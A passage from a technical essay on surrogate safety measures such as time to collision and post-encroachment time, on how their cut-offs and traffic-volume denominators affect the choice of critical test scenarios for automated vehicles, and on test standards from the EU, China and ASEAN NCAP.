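required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

The 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s requires braking at 100 / 60, or about 1.7 m/s², which is gentle. Dividing the closing speed by twice the TTC gives the same result, so at the same TTC, a vehicle closing twice as fast has to brake twice as hard. Much of the debate about thresholds concerns this effect of speed.

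The formula gives zero for two cars at equal speed, however close they are, so like TTC it misses the risk of a short gap. It also allows no time for the driver to react, and a car may be able to brake at 6 m/s² on dry asphalt but not in heavy rain. As one remedy, Westhofen and colleagues describe dividing the required deceleration by the maximum the vehicle can achieve. A result of one or more means that braking alone can't prevent the collision.

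Westhofen and colleagues also choose measures for a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. They drop TTC, because a simple motion model may predict no collision for most of the encounter, and keep PET and required deceleration, among others. Keeping required deceleration seems a little odd, since it has the same problem and is zero whenever the model predicts no collision. The choice rests largely on expert judgement, and they call for more data to test it. For urban junctions, they mention a variant that counts required acceleration only when the two road users' predicted arrival times are close together.

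### How the cut-off determines the count

Counting conflicts with any of these measures requires a threshold. Suppose a camera records ten PETs in one hour of left turns at a junction: 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.3 and 4.0 s. A threshold of 1.0 s gives two conflicts in that hour, 1.5 s gives four and 3.0 s gives eight.

This matters more because a looser cut-off doesn't raise the count everywhere in proportion. The table adds a second invented junction, where most drivers leave large gaps but a few leave very small ones, with PETs of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 3.2 and 3.6 s.

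| PET cut-off | Conflicts per hour, first junction | Conflicts per hour, second junction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 s | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 s | 4 | 3 |
| 3.0 s | 8 | 3 |

The second junction looks worse at the 1.0 s cut-off, but the first looks worse at the other two. A half-second difference in the cut-off would therefore change where a tester looks for critical scenarios.

The conflict rate also depends on how conflicts are counted. *PRISA* divides the number of conflict instances by the number of lidar frames, so a pair of cars that stays below the threshold for many frames is counted many times. With a TTC cut-off of 1.5 s, the rate stayed below 100% at every site, meaning fewer than one conflict per frame on average. At 2.5 s, it was 102.7% at one intersection and 113.3% at another. *PRISA* attributes these high rates to several pairs of vehicles being in conflict at the same time, not to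 distinct critical events.

### Where 1.5 seconds came from

General Motors researchers popularized counting conflicts in 1968. In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, Hayward (1972) proposed time to collision (TTC), the time remaining until collision, as the unit for an objective scale of danger. During a near miss, TTC falls to a minimum, then rises once a road user brakes or swerves. Hayward used that minimum to measure how close the two road users had come to colliding.

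The familiar 1.5 s cut-off has a clearer origin in Sweden. In *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Davis, Hourdos and Xiong recount that Swedish researchers measured the TTC when a road user began to evade, rather than the lowest TTC reached. They called a conflict at an urban intersection serious if this value was below 1.5 s. *Traffic Conflicts for Road User Safety Studies* later found in experiments that a TTC of 1.5 s was a reasonable index of hazard, although its method also used an observer's opinion of the risk.

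The 1.5 s threshold is easy to defend as a rule of thumb because it is about how long a driver takes to react, and the EU regulation assumes the same reaction time for human drivers in its turning rule. A driver with less time than that before a collision has no time left to brake after reacting. However, the Swedish rule uses the TTC when the driver starts evasive action, while Hayward's measure uses the lowest TTC during the event. If a driver starts braking at a TTC of 1.8 s and the value then falls to 1.3 s, the event is a conflict by the minimum TTC but not a serious conflict by the Swedish rule.

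American practice began with roadside observers, for whom Parker and Zegeer (1989) wrote the federal manual, *Traffic conflict techniques for safety and operations*. Software can time a gap to a tenth of a second, which human observers can't be expected to do. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) introduced SSAM, a program that finds conflicts in the vehicle paths produced by traffic simulators. *PRISA* describes 1.5 s as SSAM's standard TTC criterion and cites it to support using the same figure.

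*AgenticConflictLens* (2026), which presents a system for finding conflicts in long traffic videos, still cites Hayward, the 1989 manual and the SSAM report. But the cut-offs used in 2026 vary by a factor of six. A pilot of video analytics at two intersections, presented to Western ITE, a regional body of traffic engineers, in *Advancing Vision Zero Through Integrated Crash and Near Miss Diagnostics*, used a strict TTC cut-off of 0.5 s. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, used a looser cut-off of 3 s as one of three conditions for labelling a road user as critical to an automated vehicle. Another Western ITE presentation, *Near Miss Data at Scale*, describes software that flags every interaction with a PET under 3 s, and a person then watches each clip.

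Some of this spread is reasonable because the thresholds serve different purposes. If a person will check every clip, a loose threshold only adds some staff time, while a strict one permanently loses events. If the threshold alone decides whether a vehicle passes a test, false alarms matter much more. Westhofen and colleagues make the same point about a related measure, the time left before a vehicle must start to brake. A value of 0.4 s may suit an ADS checking whether braking is still an option, but would probably miss too many events if used to filter a large database.

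### One cut-off or many

The usual argument for a single threshold is that everybody can apply it. Engineers can compare junctions in different cities, and manufacturers know in advance what will count as a conflict. An authority that sets its own threshold may also be tempted to improve a bad junction's figures by adjusting the definition.

The main argument against a fixed time threshold is that it ignores speed. When the Swedish researchers extended their method from urban to rural intersections, they found that 1.5 s no longer worked unless they took speed into account. In 2006, Svensson and Hydén proposed grading conflicts by TTC divided by closing speed. American work on collision warnings produced a similar criterion, using curves in which the critical gap grows with the square of the closing speed. Both approaches amount to a limit on required deceleration.

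The EU regulation does something similar for vehicles that cut in. The ADS must avoid a collision if the TTC, at the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into its lane, is above

closing speed / (2 × braking) + delay before braking starts + half the time needed to reach full braking.

For most vehicles, the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 s and a build-up of 0.3 s. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, it assumes 2.4 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.12 s. The table compares the resulting limits with the braking needed at a fixed TTC of 1.5 s, ignoring any delay.

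| Closing speed | Braking needed at a TTC of 1.5 s | EU cut-in limit, most vehicles | EU cut-in limit, standing passengers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 km/h | 0.9 m/s² | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 30 km/h | 2.8 m/s² | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 5.6 m/s² | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

At a closing speed of 10 km/h, a cut-in at 1.5 s requires only light braking. At 60 km/h, 1.5 s is below the regulation's limit, so the ADS is not required to avoid the collision. A fixed cut-off of 1.5 s is a poor basis for choosing tests because it would put a trivial event and a possibly unavoidable crash in the same category. The last column shows that passengers also matter, since a cut-in that is easy for a robotaxi may be too much for a shuttle with standing passengers.

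How well a measure works also depends on the type of road user. A car can't suddenly move sideways, but a pedestrian can stop, turn or start running within a step. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested several measures on 161,744 frames of simulated driving that included crashes. When TTC marked a pedestrian as critical, it was correct 99% of the time, but it detected only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical. A measure based on the area a pedestrian could reach detected 45% of them and was correct 96% of the time.

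The 3% is partly a result of broad labelling. One of the two labelling methods counts every pedestrian who could reach the ego vehicle's path, whichever way they are walking, and most of them would never have stepped into the road. Even so, a measure that assumes people will keep walking in a straight line is badly suited to finding those who might change direction.

Dutch researchers had earlier used a different limit for pedestrians, calling a conflict serious if somebody reacted suddenly to avoid a collision and the two road users came within about a metre of each other. This definition covers a pedestrian who suddenly steps back onto the kerb, which TTC and PET can both miss, but observers may disagree about what counts as sudden.

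Differences between sites are harder to account for. One measure in the review by Westhofen and colleagues combines PET with the energy of a possible crash, and includes a factor that analysts are meant to calibrate for the country, the road layout or the visibility. Such calibration makes sense if drivers in one town routinely leave gaps that would alarm drivers in another. But if everybody at a junction cuts in close, a threshold fitted to that junction will treat this as normal, so the most dangerous sites may end up with the least strict definitions of a conflict.

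*HERMES* (2026), a method for predicting conflicts at signalized intersections, concludes from earlier work that evidence increasingly favours several measures over a single threshold. Using several measures helps with the blind spots, but each needs its own cut-off, and the tester needs a rule for combining them. For speed alone, a simpler solution is to fix the braking and reaction time that count as reasonable and derive the TTC limit from them. This keeps one published standard while separating gentle slowdowns from emergency stops. Site-specific limits need a stronger justification, ideally crash records showing that a given near miss is less dangerous at that site.

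### Whether conflicts predict crashes

Early studies of the link between conflicts and crashes had mixed results. Davis and colleagues cite two from 1984 whose graphs show crashes rising with conflicts, but also larger studies from 1984 and 1985 in which crashes rose, stayed flat or fell as conflicts increased. The Dutch study of pedestrians found a clear link when it counted only serious conflicts.

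In 1982 the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer argued that correlation was the wrong test. If a conflict is an opportunity for a crash, then

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crashes per conflict.

The Swedish researchers put the last term at around 10⁻⁵ for their serious conflicts, or one crash per 100,000 conflicts. At that rate, a junction with 48 serious conflicts a day would have 17,520 conflicts and about 0.18 crashes a year, or roughly one crash every six years. Even if these figures are exactly right, there is about a 40% chance that five years of records will contain no crash. A comparison of a few such junctions can therefore show hardly any correlation between conflicts and recorded crashes, even though the conflict count is a good guide to the long-run risk.

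Hauer's argument supports using conflict counts despite the weak correlations, but only if the ratio of crashes to conflicts is stable. If one junction has a crash per 50,000 conflicts and another has a crash per 200,000, the second could have three times as many conflicts and still be safer. Mixing mild and serious conflicts makes the ratio less stable, because a mild conflict is presumably much less likely to end in a crash. That is a good reason to set a strict cut-off, though it leaves fewer events to count.

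The Federal Highway Administration's study covered the most sites of these comparisons. Its researchers simulated morning peak traffic at 83 intersections in British Columbia, counted the conflicts with SSAM, and compared the counts with real crash records, including through linear and non-linear regressions of crashes on conflicts. Such regressions can be no more reliable than the simulated driving behind them, and the same project gives good reason to doubt that driving. The researchers also modelled five real intersections in four commercial or academic simulators and ran the results through SSAM. For the morning peak hour at one intersection, the simulators produced 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts.

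The differences between simulators varied by intersection, so an analyst could not correct for them by rescaling the counts. At another of the five intersections the totals were 59, 128, 46 and 138, and the simulator that had given five times as many conflicts as the lowest one now gave fewer than that one. Simulated drivers follow rules for keeping their distance and accepting gaps, and near misses depend on the details that those rules simplify. Conflict counts from a simulator may help to compare two layouts of the same junction, which was one of the Federal Highway Administration's aims, but they are weak evidence for any particular cut-off in seconds.

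Cameras avoid this problem by recording real drivers. Kittelson's *Breaking down video based conflict monitoring*, an explainer from a US engineering consultancy, describes a study for Pennsylvania's transport department in which engineers watched 100 software-flagged events at each of 15 intersections. The events they confirmed as conflicts correlated strongly with five years of crash data.

That is better evidence than a simulation, but 15 sites is a small sample. Reviewing the same number of clips at every site mostly shows what share of the flagged events were real, rather than how often conflicts happen. Busy junctions also tend to have more conflicts and more crashes because more people use them, so a fair test has to account for traffic volume.

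*Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* takes a narrower approach that seems more promising. It counts short PETs separately for each area where two streams of traffic cross, and uses an equation to estimate the yearly number of right-angle collisions there. This matches the type of conflict to the type of collision, which matters because near misses between crossing cars are of little use for predicting rear-end crashes. The counts can come from video, which needs only one observer, or from people with stopwatches, who make more mistakes when traffic is heavy or an approach has several lanes.

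A tester can use this link without a cut-off. In 2008 Saunier and Sayed suggested a crash probability that falls smoothly as TTC rises, so that an event at 1.4 s counts for slightly more than one at 1.6 s. A cut-off between the two would count the first fully and ignore the second. The smooth curve removes that arbitrary step, but someone still has to choose how quickly the probability falls, and most sites have too few crashes to check the choice.

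### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

Researchers use extreme value theory to try to estimate how often crashes occur without any crash records. Engineers use the same theory to estimate floods higher than any yet measured. In traffic studies, researchers treat a collision as a near miss with a PET or TTC of zero, so the distribution of very small values should indicate how often zero will occur.

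In the version called peaks over threshold, the analyst picks a cut-off u and takes the shortfall, u − PET, for each event below it. If u is strict enough, theory says that the shortfalls should roughly follow a known curve, the generalized Pareto distribution:

probability that a shortfall exceeds y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The tail is long when ξ is positive and stops at a finite point when ξ is negative. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A PET of zero means a shortfall of u, so the expected number of collisions per hour is the number of events below the cut-off multiplied by the curve's value at u.

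The ten PETs from the left turn show how sensitive the crash estimate is to ξ. Four of them fall below a cut-off of 1.5 s, with shortfalls of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 s and an average of 0.475 s. If ξ is zero, about 4% of such events would be collisions. That is 0.17 an hour, or about one crash every six hours, which is too high for a junction to stay open. If ξ is −0.5 and the average is the same, the largest possible shortfall is about 1.43 s, so the PET can never reach zero and the predicted crash rate is zero. Four observations are too few to tell which curve is right, so the method needs far more data than one hour at one junction.

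The theory provides a way to test a threshold. If the curve fits at one cut-off, it should fit at every stricter one with the same ξ. The analyst can fit it at 3.0 s, 2.5 s, 2.0 s and so on, and look for the point where ξ becomes stable. The loosest cut-off in the stable range is the best choice, because it keeps the most data. At 3.0 s the sample probably includes many turns by drivers who judged the gap well, and their behaviour is weak evidence about crashes. At very strict cut-offs, few events remain and ξ fluctuates by chance, so choosing the stable range still takes some judgement.

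*Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) calls the choice of threshold a bottleneck for conflict studies and credits extreme value theory with replacing ad hoc cut-offs with defensible ones. It also objects that these are still statistical cut-offs, chosen without considering how drivers perceive or respond to risk. This objection is fair if the aim is to find events that people experience as dangerous, but it matters less for predicting crashes, because a driver who doesn't notice an oncoming car feels no danger.

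Unnoticed danger is a bigger problem for the extrapolation itself. Suppose most short PETs come from drivers who saw the oncoming car and decided they had enough time, while most crashes come from drivers who didn't see it. The two groups may have quite different patterns, in which case even a large amount of data on the first can't be used to estimate the crash rate of the second. In 1996 Campbell and colleagues fitted extreme value curves to drivers' following distances, TTCs and available reaction times. For all three, the estimated probability of a crash was zero, which can't be right for real traffic. They warned that the method works only if crashes and ordinary driving come from the same distribution.

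Davis and colleagues set out this objection formally, but they also report a partial success. In 2006 Songchitruksa and Tarko used PETs from video of intersections and let the curve vary with traffic flow. Their predicted number of crashes was consistent with the recorded number at some, but not all, of the intersections. Extreme value theory is therefore a more disciplined way to choose a cut-off than copying 1.5 s from an earlier paper, but a stable ξ only shows that the curve describes the near misses well. Crash records are still needed to check the extrapolation to crashes.

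### Human cut-offs and automated drivers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from human drivers, but the 1.5 s threshold is meant to allow for reaction time, which is shorter for an ADS. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the EU cut-in limit for most vehicles would rise from 0.94 s to 2.34 s if the formula used a human reaction time of 1.5 s instead of the 0.1 s it allows an ADS. A cut-in at 1.5 s is therefore an emergency that a typical driver may not escape, but an ADS should handle it with some margin.

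The 0.1 s applies only once the ADS has recognised the danger. The regulation allows for this by requiring the ADS to avoid the collision only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 s before cutting in. An ADS that takes two seconds to recognise a car through spray has lost its advantage, and a cut-off based only on braking will not show this loss.

Westhofen and colleagues warn that suitable TTC thresholds may differ between human and automated drivers. They add that an ADS might avoid a collision by steering at the last moment, which people seldom do. A measure based on the last chance to brake would then classify some collisions as unavoidable when the ADS could still avoid them.

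It is sensible to set the cut-off according to who has to react, as the EU regulation does with its separate figures for cutting in and turning, rather than simply lowering it for automated vehicles. In the left turn, the oncoming driver has to brake when the ego vehicle pulls out, and doesn't react any faster just because the other car is automated. A low cut-off based on the ego vehicle's reaction time would allow a turn that leaves the oncoming driver no time to respond. Similarly, an automated car that brakes at 6 m/s² may avoid the pedestrian but get hit from behind because the following driver can't react in time.

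Test designers have nevertheless been quick to borrow the human measures. For example, in *SG-CADVLM*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a 78% reduction in PET as evidence that their program generates harder test scenarios for automated vehicles. A shorter PET leaves less room for error, but it doesn't show how much harder the scenario is for an ADS, whose mistakes may depend more on what it detects than on how much time it has.

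The number of crashes per conflict is even less likely to carry over. In the causal model that Davis and colleagues propose, this ratio depends on how well drivers evade a crash once a conflict has begun. Changing the driver therefore changes the ratio, possibly in different directions for different conflicts. An ADS may avoid a crash in nearly every conflict it detects, but in hardly any that it fails to detect. If a fleet has half as many conflicts as human drivers, it could have much more or much less than half as many crashes.

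The ratio between conflicts and crashes for automated vehicles therefore has to come from data on automated vehicles. Waymo's crash counts are precise enough for a first estimate, if somebody also counts the conflicts. Chance alone would make its count of 88 front-to-rear injury crashes uncertain by about 11%, and its count of 15 at intersections by about 26%. But where a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo car, the ratio would mostly reflect how well people brake behind one.

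## Counting conflicts and allowing for traffic volume

A junction with eight recorded conflicts isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with three, because it may have more traffic. To compare the two, a tester has to convert each count into a frequency by dividing it by a measure of exposure. Different measures of exposure can rank the same junctions differently.

### Two junctions, several denominators

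The table compares two invented junctions where drivers turn left across oncoming traffic. Each count covers one hour of video and uses the same method and cut-off for detecting a conflict.

| | Junction A | Junction B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-turning vehicles per hour | 200 | 50 |
| Oncoming vehicles per hour | 800 | 300 |
| Conflicts per hour | 8 | 3 |
| Conflicts per 1,000 entering vehicles | 8.0 | 8.6 |
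| Conflicts per 100 left turns | 4 | 6 |
| Conflicts per 1,000 possible encounters | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A possible encounter is any pair of one left-turning vehicle and one oncoming vehicle in the same hour, so junction A has 200 × 800 = 160,000 possible encounters and junction B has 50 × 300 = 15,000.

Junction A has nearly three times as many conflicts per hour as B. The two have similar rates per entering vehicle, but B's rate per possible encounter is four times as high. These figures suit different purposes. A town with money for one set of traffic lights should probably look at the hourly count, since more people get into danger at A. A robotaxi operator needs the risk per turn. If its cars drove like everybody else's, they would have a conflict in one turn out of 25 at A and one out of 17 at B. A tester looking for places where the layout or local habits make a left turn unusually hard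 should compare conflicts per possible encounter, and would start with B.

Distance is the usual denominator for whole fleets, but it works badly at a junction. *Modeling Intersection Crash Counts and Traffic Volume* (Federal Highway Administration, 1997) treats vehicle miles as a plausible measure for crashes in which a car runs off the road, but a poor one for head-on crashes. A head-on crash requires two vehicles to meet, and on a given stretch of road the number of meetings grows with the square of the miles driven, so doubling the traffic quadruples the meetings. Inside a junction, a rate per mile would also imply that crashes increase in proportion to the width of the roads, and there is little reason to believe that.

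### What the product of two flows assumes

Most of the 160,000 pairs at junction A are many minutes apart and could never collide. If vehicles arrive at random, about 133 of the pairs reach the crossing point within a given three-second window of each other (200 × 800 × 3 / 3,600). At junction B, 12.5 pairs do. About 6% of these close arrivals involve a conflict at A, compared with 24% at B. The ratio is still four to one, but the percentages are easier to interpret than 0.05 and 0.20.

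The product also depends on how long the tester counts. Over two identical hours at junction A, the conflicts double to 16, but the product of the total flows quadruples to 400 × 1,600 = 640,000. The rate therefore falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and the junction appears half as dangerous. To avoid this, the tester has to multiply the flows for each hour separately and then add the products.

Daily totals cause a related error, for which the Federal Highway Administration gives a formula. If x and y are the two flows in each of n periods, with averages x̄ and ȳ, then

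Σxy = (Σx · Σy) / n + R · √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where R is the correlation between the flows. Suppose junction A has its 200 and 800 vehicles in a peak hour, and 50 and 200 in a quiet one. The hourly products add up to 170,000. The averages, 125 and 500, give only 125,000 over the two hours. The missing 45,000 is the last term of the formula. It is large because both streams are busy at the same time, as they usually are. A tester who has only daily totals will underestimate the encounters, here by about a quarter, and make the junction look worse than it is.

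Traffic lights weaken the link further. If left-turning drivers at junction A have a green arrow while oncoming traffic waits, the product is still 160,000 but almost none of those encounters can happen. Signals reduce encounters inside a junction and create more opportunities for rear-end collisions just outside it. The size of each effect depends on the length of each signal phase. Even without signals, many drivers at A wait. Oncoming cars arrive every 4.5 seconds on average at A and every 12 seconds at B, so for a driver who wants a six-second gap, about 26% of the gaps at A are long enough, compared with 61% at B. The low rate per encounter at A may therefore partly reflect how often drivers there have to wait.

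Another common denominator is the square root of the product of the flows. The Federal Highway Administration lists it among the measures researchers use for pedestrians and cyclists, along with simple volume, the sum of the entering flows and the product itself. Dividing by the square root gives 20 conflicts per 1,000 at junction A and 24.5 at junction B, so B is only slightly worse by this measure.

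The differences arise because dividing by a quantity assumes that conflicts grow in proportion to it. A more general form is

expected conflicts = a · xᵇ · yᶜ,

where b and c are both 1 for the product and both ½ for its square root. With data from enough junctions, an analyst can estimate the exponents instead of assuming them, and then ask whether a particular junction has more conflicts than its traffic would lead one to expect.

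This is probably the best approach where the data exist, but the 1997 report lists several problems with it, based on crash models for signalized junctions. Most junctions in a typical sample have medium traffic volumes, so the fitted curve depends mainly on them and becomes less accurate towards either end of the range. The traffic figures may also be poor, because analysts often apply one average daily volume to a long stretch of road, including several neighbouring junctions where nobody has counted traffic. Finally, if different types of crash are added together, the formula no longer holds for the total, even if each type follows it.

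One hour of video is also far too little. If A and B were equally dangerous per encounter, B would still produce at least three of the 11 conflicts about 6% of the time. The Federal Highway Administration illustrates the same problem with crashes. Most junctions that average four crashes a year will record between 5 and 19 in three years. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 100 events, much as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for deaths. If conflicts occur independently, collecting that many would take about 12.5 hours at A and 33 hours at B.

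Zegeer and Deen found that nearly half of 209 locations in Kentucky classed as hazardous on the basis of crashes were listed because of random variation. Conflicts accumulate much faster than crashes, but a tester who ranks junctions after counting conflicts for a single morning could also mistake random variation for a real hazard.

### Why volume can't tell free traffic from a jam

Density is the number of vehicles on a given length of road at one moment. Speed connects it to volume:

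volume = density × speed.

A roadside counter can give the same hourly figure for sparse, fast traffic and dense, slow traffic. If 720 vehicles an hour travel along one motorway lane at 100 km/h, there are 7.2 vehicles on each kilometre, and the average distance from the front of one to the front of the next is about 140 m. At 7.2 km/h, the same hourly figure means 100 vehicles on each kilometre and an average distance of only 10 m.

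Traffic engineers usually treat a motorway as free-flowing below about 7 or 8 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. Above roughly 19, the flow becomes unstable and a minor incident can cause stop-and-go driving. Above about 42, the flow has broken down, and traffic stands still somewhere between 115 and 155. The two examples are therefore near opposite ends of the scale.

Traffic volume can fall as a jam gets worse. If the lane fills up to 110 vehicles per kilometre and slows to 5 km/h, the volume drops to 550 vehicles an hour. A rule that required at least 600 vehicles an hour per lane would include the free-flowing motorway and the milder jam but exclude the worse jam.

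For an ADS, density better reflects how difficult the driving is, because it determines how many road users the software has to track at once. The free-flowing lane usually has no more than one vehicle in the next 100 m, and the jam has about ten. But density alone doesn't show how fast the vehicles are moving, so a useful description of the traffic needs two of the three quantities.

Engineers often summarize traffic conditions as a level of service, a grade from A to F defined in the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference. The grade depends on density on motorways and on average delay at traffic lights, so it mainly describes how well traffic moves. A junction with long red phases can get a bad grade even when there are few cars and little danger. Level of service is therefore a convenient label for test conditions but a weak reason for calling a scenario critical.

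### More traffic, more conflicts, lower speeds

In a set of 94 conflict surveys, the hourly number of conflicts correlated reasonably well with traffic volume, both at junctions with signals and at those without. However, Zegeer and Deen estimated from conflict counts at five intersections in central Kentucky that volume explains only about 30% of the variation in conflicts. Five sites are too few to establish the figure, but if it is roughly right, a tester who picks junctions by volume will miss many of those with the most conflicts. Counting errors are unlikely to explain the rest of the variation, since two observers watching the same traffic agreed closely, with correlations as high as 0.93.

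In principle, conflicts should become milder as traffic gets heavier, though this is harder to establish. Cars in congested traffic close on each other slowly, so they need less braking at the same TTC. A collision at a closing speed of 2 m/s would also involve a twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 10 m/s.

Part of the increase in conflicts may come from the cut-off. In stop-and-go traffic, drivers constantly roll up to within a couple of metres of the car ahead, and a TTC limit of 1.5 s counts many of these harmless approaches as conflicts. A limit on required deceleration would leave most of them out. On the same congested road, a tester using the TTC limit could report a sharp rise in conflicts while one using the deceleration limit reports hardly any.

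In the 94 surveys, the hourly number of severe conflicts also correlated reasonably well with traffic volume, which is a reason for caution about the argument that conflicts are milder in heavy traffic. Severe conflicts could still make up a smaller share of the total on busy roads, but a busy junction may have more of them in absolute terms. The surveys also compared different junctions, not the same junction at different volumes. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to record closing speeds at the same sites in free and congested traffic, and use a measure of severity that doesn't itself depend on volume.

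Congestion also creates dangers that are not visible in the average speed. The most dangerous place in a motorway jam is usually the back of the queue. Traffic inside the jam is moving at walking pace, but a driver who arrives at 100 km/h and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 64 m to stop, not counting reaction time. In towns, a queue can hide a cyclist. For example, an oncoming driver stops to let the ego vehicle turn left, and a cyclist passes the stationary cars at 20 km/h. At that moment, the traffic volume and average speed in the oncoming lane are both zero.

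### Traffic figures in test rules

Testers have little precedent for setting a minimum traffic volume for critical scenarios. Some official documents give traffic figures, but mostly as criteria for deciding which roads are safe enough for a test.

The most detailed figures are in *Safety risk assessment specification for autonomous vehicles road testing* (2024), a standard from the Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui Administrations for Market Regulation. It sorts public roads into four grades of risk, with grade I the safest. On a main urban road with a design speed of up to 60 km/h, the limit is 500 vehicles an hour in each lane for grade I and 850 for grade II. Busier roads belong in grades III and IV. The grade II limit for urban expressways is 1,100. All the figures are hourly volumes averaged over the day.

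Developers have to do grade I tests by day, outside the rush hour and in good weather. The standard recommends that they finish testing on each grade before moving to the next. It therefore limits traffic volume in early tests to protect the public from an immature ADS. A tester looking for critical scenarios wants almost the opposite conditions, but the same scale could serve both purposes.

The number of grades is explicitly modelled on China's warning system for emergencies, but that doesn't explain why the line should be at 850 vehicles rather than 700 or 1,000. The tables are in annexes that are for information only, so an authority can depart from them. The unit makes a large difference at Junction A. If its 800 oncoming vehicles share two lanes, the volume is 400 per lane, which is within the limit for the safest grade. If they all use one lane, the volume is close to the upper limit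 of grade II.

The standard sensibly adds an index based on travel speed, with four levels from clear to blocked, to distinguish free traffic from a jam. But some roads fit none of the grades that combine this index with traffic volume. For example, a main road that is congested for much of the day may carry fewer than 850 vehicles an hour per lane, which is too few for grades III and IV, while its traffic moves too slowly for grades I and II.

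The same standard also uses traffic volume as a weight. The assessor multiplies the probability and severity of each type of crash by coefficients for the speed limit, daily traffic, weather and so on, then adds up the results. The coefficient for traffic rises from 0.01 on a road with fewer than 100 vehicles a day to 1.00 on one with more than 15,000. The table applies the published coefficients to crashes at a level crossroads without signals, with a 50 km/h limit and otherwise favourable conditions. It leaves out the other types of crash, which would raise the total.

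| Vehicles per day | Coefficient for traffic | Risk score | Grade for that score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100–1,000 | 0.08 | 2.0 | I |
| 1,000–5,000 | 0.15 | 3.8 | II |
| 5,000–10,000 | 0.28 | 7.1 | II |
| 10,000–15,000 | 0.50 | 12.7 | III |
| More than 15,000 | 1.00 | 25.4 | IV |

The layout is identical in every row, so traffic alone moves the crossroads through all four grades. In practice it could never be in grade I, which excludes junctions without signals. The coefficient also jumps at each boundary, so the score rises from 7.1 at 9,900 vehicles a day to 12.7 at 10,100, a change in traffic that no driver would notice. The assessor applies both the weighted score and the separate hourly limits, so heavy traffic counts against a road twice.

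The speed limit affects the score more than traffic volume does in this scheme. Raising the limit from 40 to 60 km/h multiplies the score by five, while increasing traffic from 4,000 to 12,000 vehicles a day multiplies it by a little over three. This fits the view that slow, crowded roads are less dangerous than one would expect from their traffic volumes, though the coefficient uses the legal limit, and drivers in a jam travel far below it.

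### Peak hours, nearby cars and test hours

Testers can't easily control traffic volume on a public road, so some specify the time of day instead. ASEAN NCAP, the crash-test programme for Southeast Asia, does this in its *Test Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* (2026). The protocol is for systems that assist a human driver, not for an ADS, but testing an ADS on public roads raises the same problem. On two fixed routes in Malaysia, the testers set off between 7:30 and 7:40 for the peak-hour test and at about 10:00 or 14:00 for the off-peak test. They drive each route three times.

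ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026) awards up to 16 of the 100 points for a section of stop-and-go traffic in the motorway test. A fixed departure time is cheap and easy to repeat, but the traffic is hard to reproduce. If one manufacturer's car is tested in the school holidays and another's on a wet Monday in term time, they may face very different queues.

For other manoeuvres, the ASEAN NCAP testers look at the vehicles close to the car under test. When it joins or leaves a motorway, for example, traffic counts as interfering if there is a vehicle between 2 and 100 m ahead in the same lane, and another in the next lane within 100 m ahead or 60 m behind. Each manoeuvre also has a version with no interfering vehicle. Describing a test by the vehicles nearby is better than using vehicles per hour, because those are the vehicles the system has to deal with.

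The distance ranges are wide, however. If spacing were random, a driver in the free-flowing lane with 7.2 vehicles per kilometre would have another vehicle between 2 and 100 m ahead about half the time. A vehicle 95 m away travelling at the same speed hardly interferes, so a car could pass the "interfering" version of a merge without having to adjust to another driver. Limits on time gap and closing speed would exclude these easy cases.

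China's national road-test standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Methods and requirements of road test for automated driving functions* (2024), requires an ADS to complete at least 72 hours of effective testing. The standard will become more important in July 2027, when China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving takes effect, because the new standard relies on it for road tests, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

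Hours have the same weakness as other denominators, since 72 hours can contain very different amounts of interaction. An ADS that makes ten left turns an hour would make 720 in that time. If it drove like the average person, it would meet about 29 conflicts at junction A or 43 at junction B, but hardly any on an empty road at night. The testers also have to check that the vehicle doesn't wait too long or disrupt other traffic. They can hardly judge either on a quiet road, so these checks need heavy traffic.

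A fixed volume would fit poorly with the new global rules. The March draft avoided explicit performance figures, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer therefore has to explain why its tests cover the traffic in its ODD. A volume of 600 vehicles an hour might be more than a village shuttle will ever meet but light traffic for a taxi in Shanghai.

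French officials also give no number. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, mentions a high density of vehicles or vulnerable road users as a situation that calls for caution. DGITM wants the regulator's list to focus on situations vehicles commonly meet. The manufacturer then has to find and justify the most severe version of each, on the principle that an ADS that can handle the extreme case will handle the milder ones.

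That principle doesn't fit traffic volume well, because the most severe left turn isn't necessarily the one with the most oncoming cars. At 800 vehicles an hour, there may be so few usable gaps that a cautious ADS just waits. At 300, there are plenty of gaps, but the oncoming cars are probably faster and the ADS has to judge each gap correctly. Li and colleagues also found that openly available autopilots lacked consistency, which is another reason to test both volumes.

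### Weighting quiet roads instead of excluding them

There is a reasonable case for some minimum, because test time is limited and an ADS that has encountered no other people has shown little about how it responds to them. *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (2020) starts from the common assumption that most everyday driving, such as along a straight, empty motorway, is irrelevant for testing.

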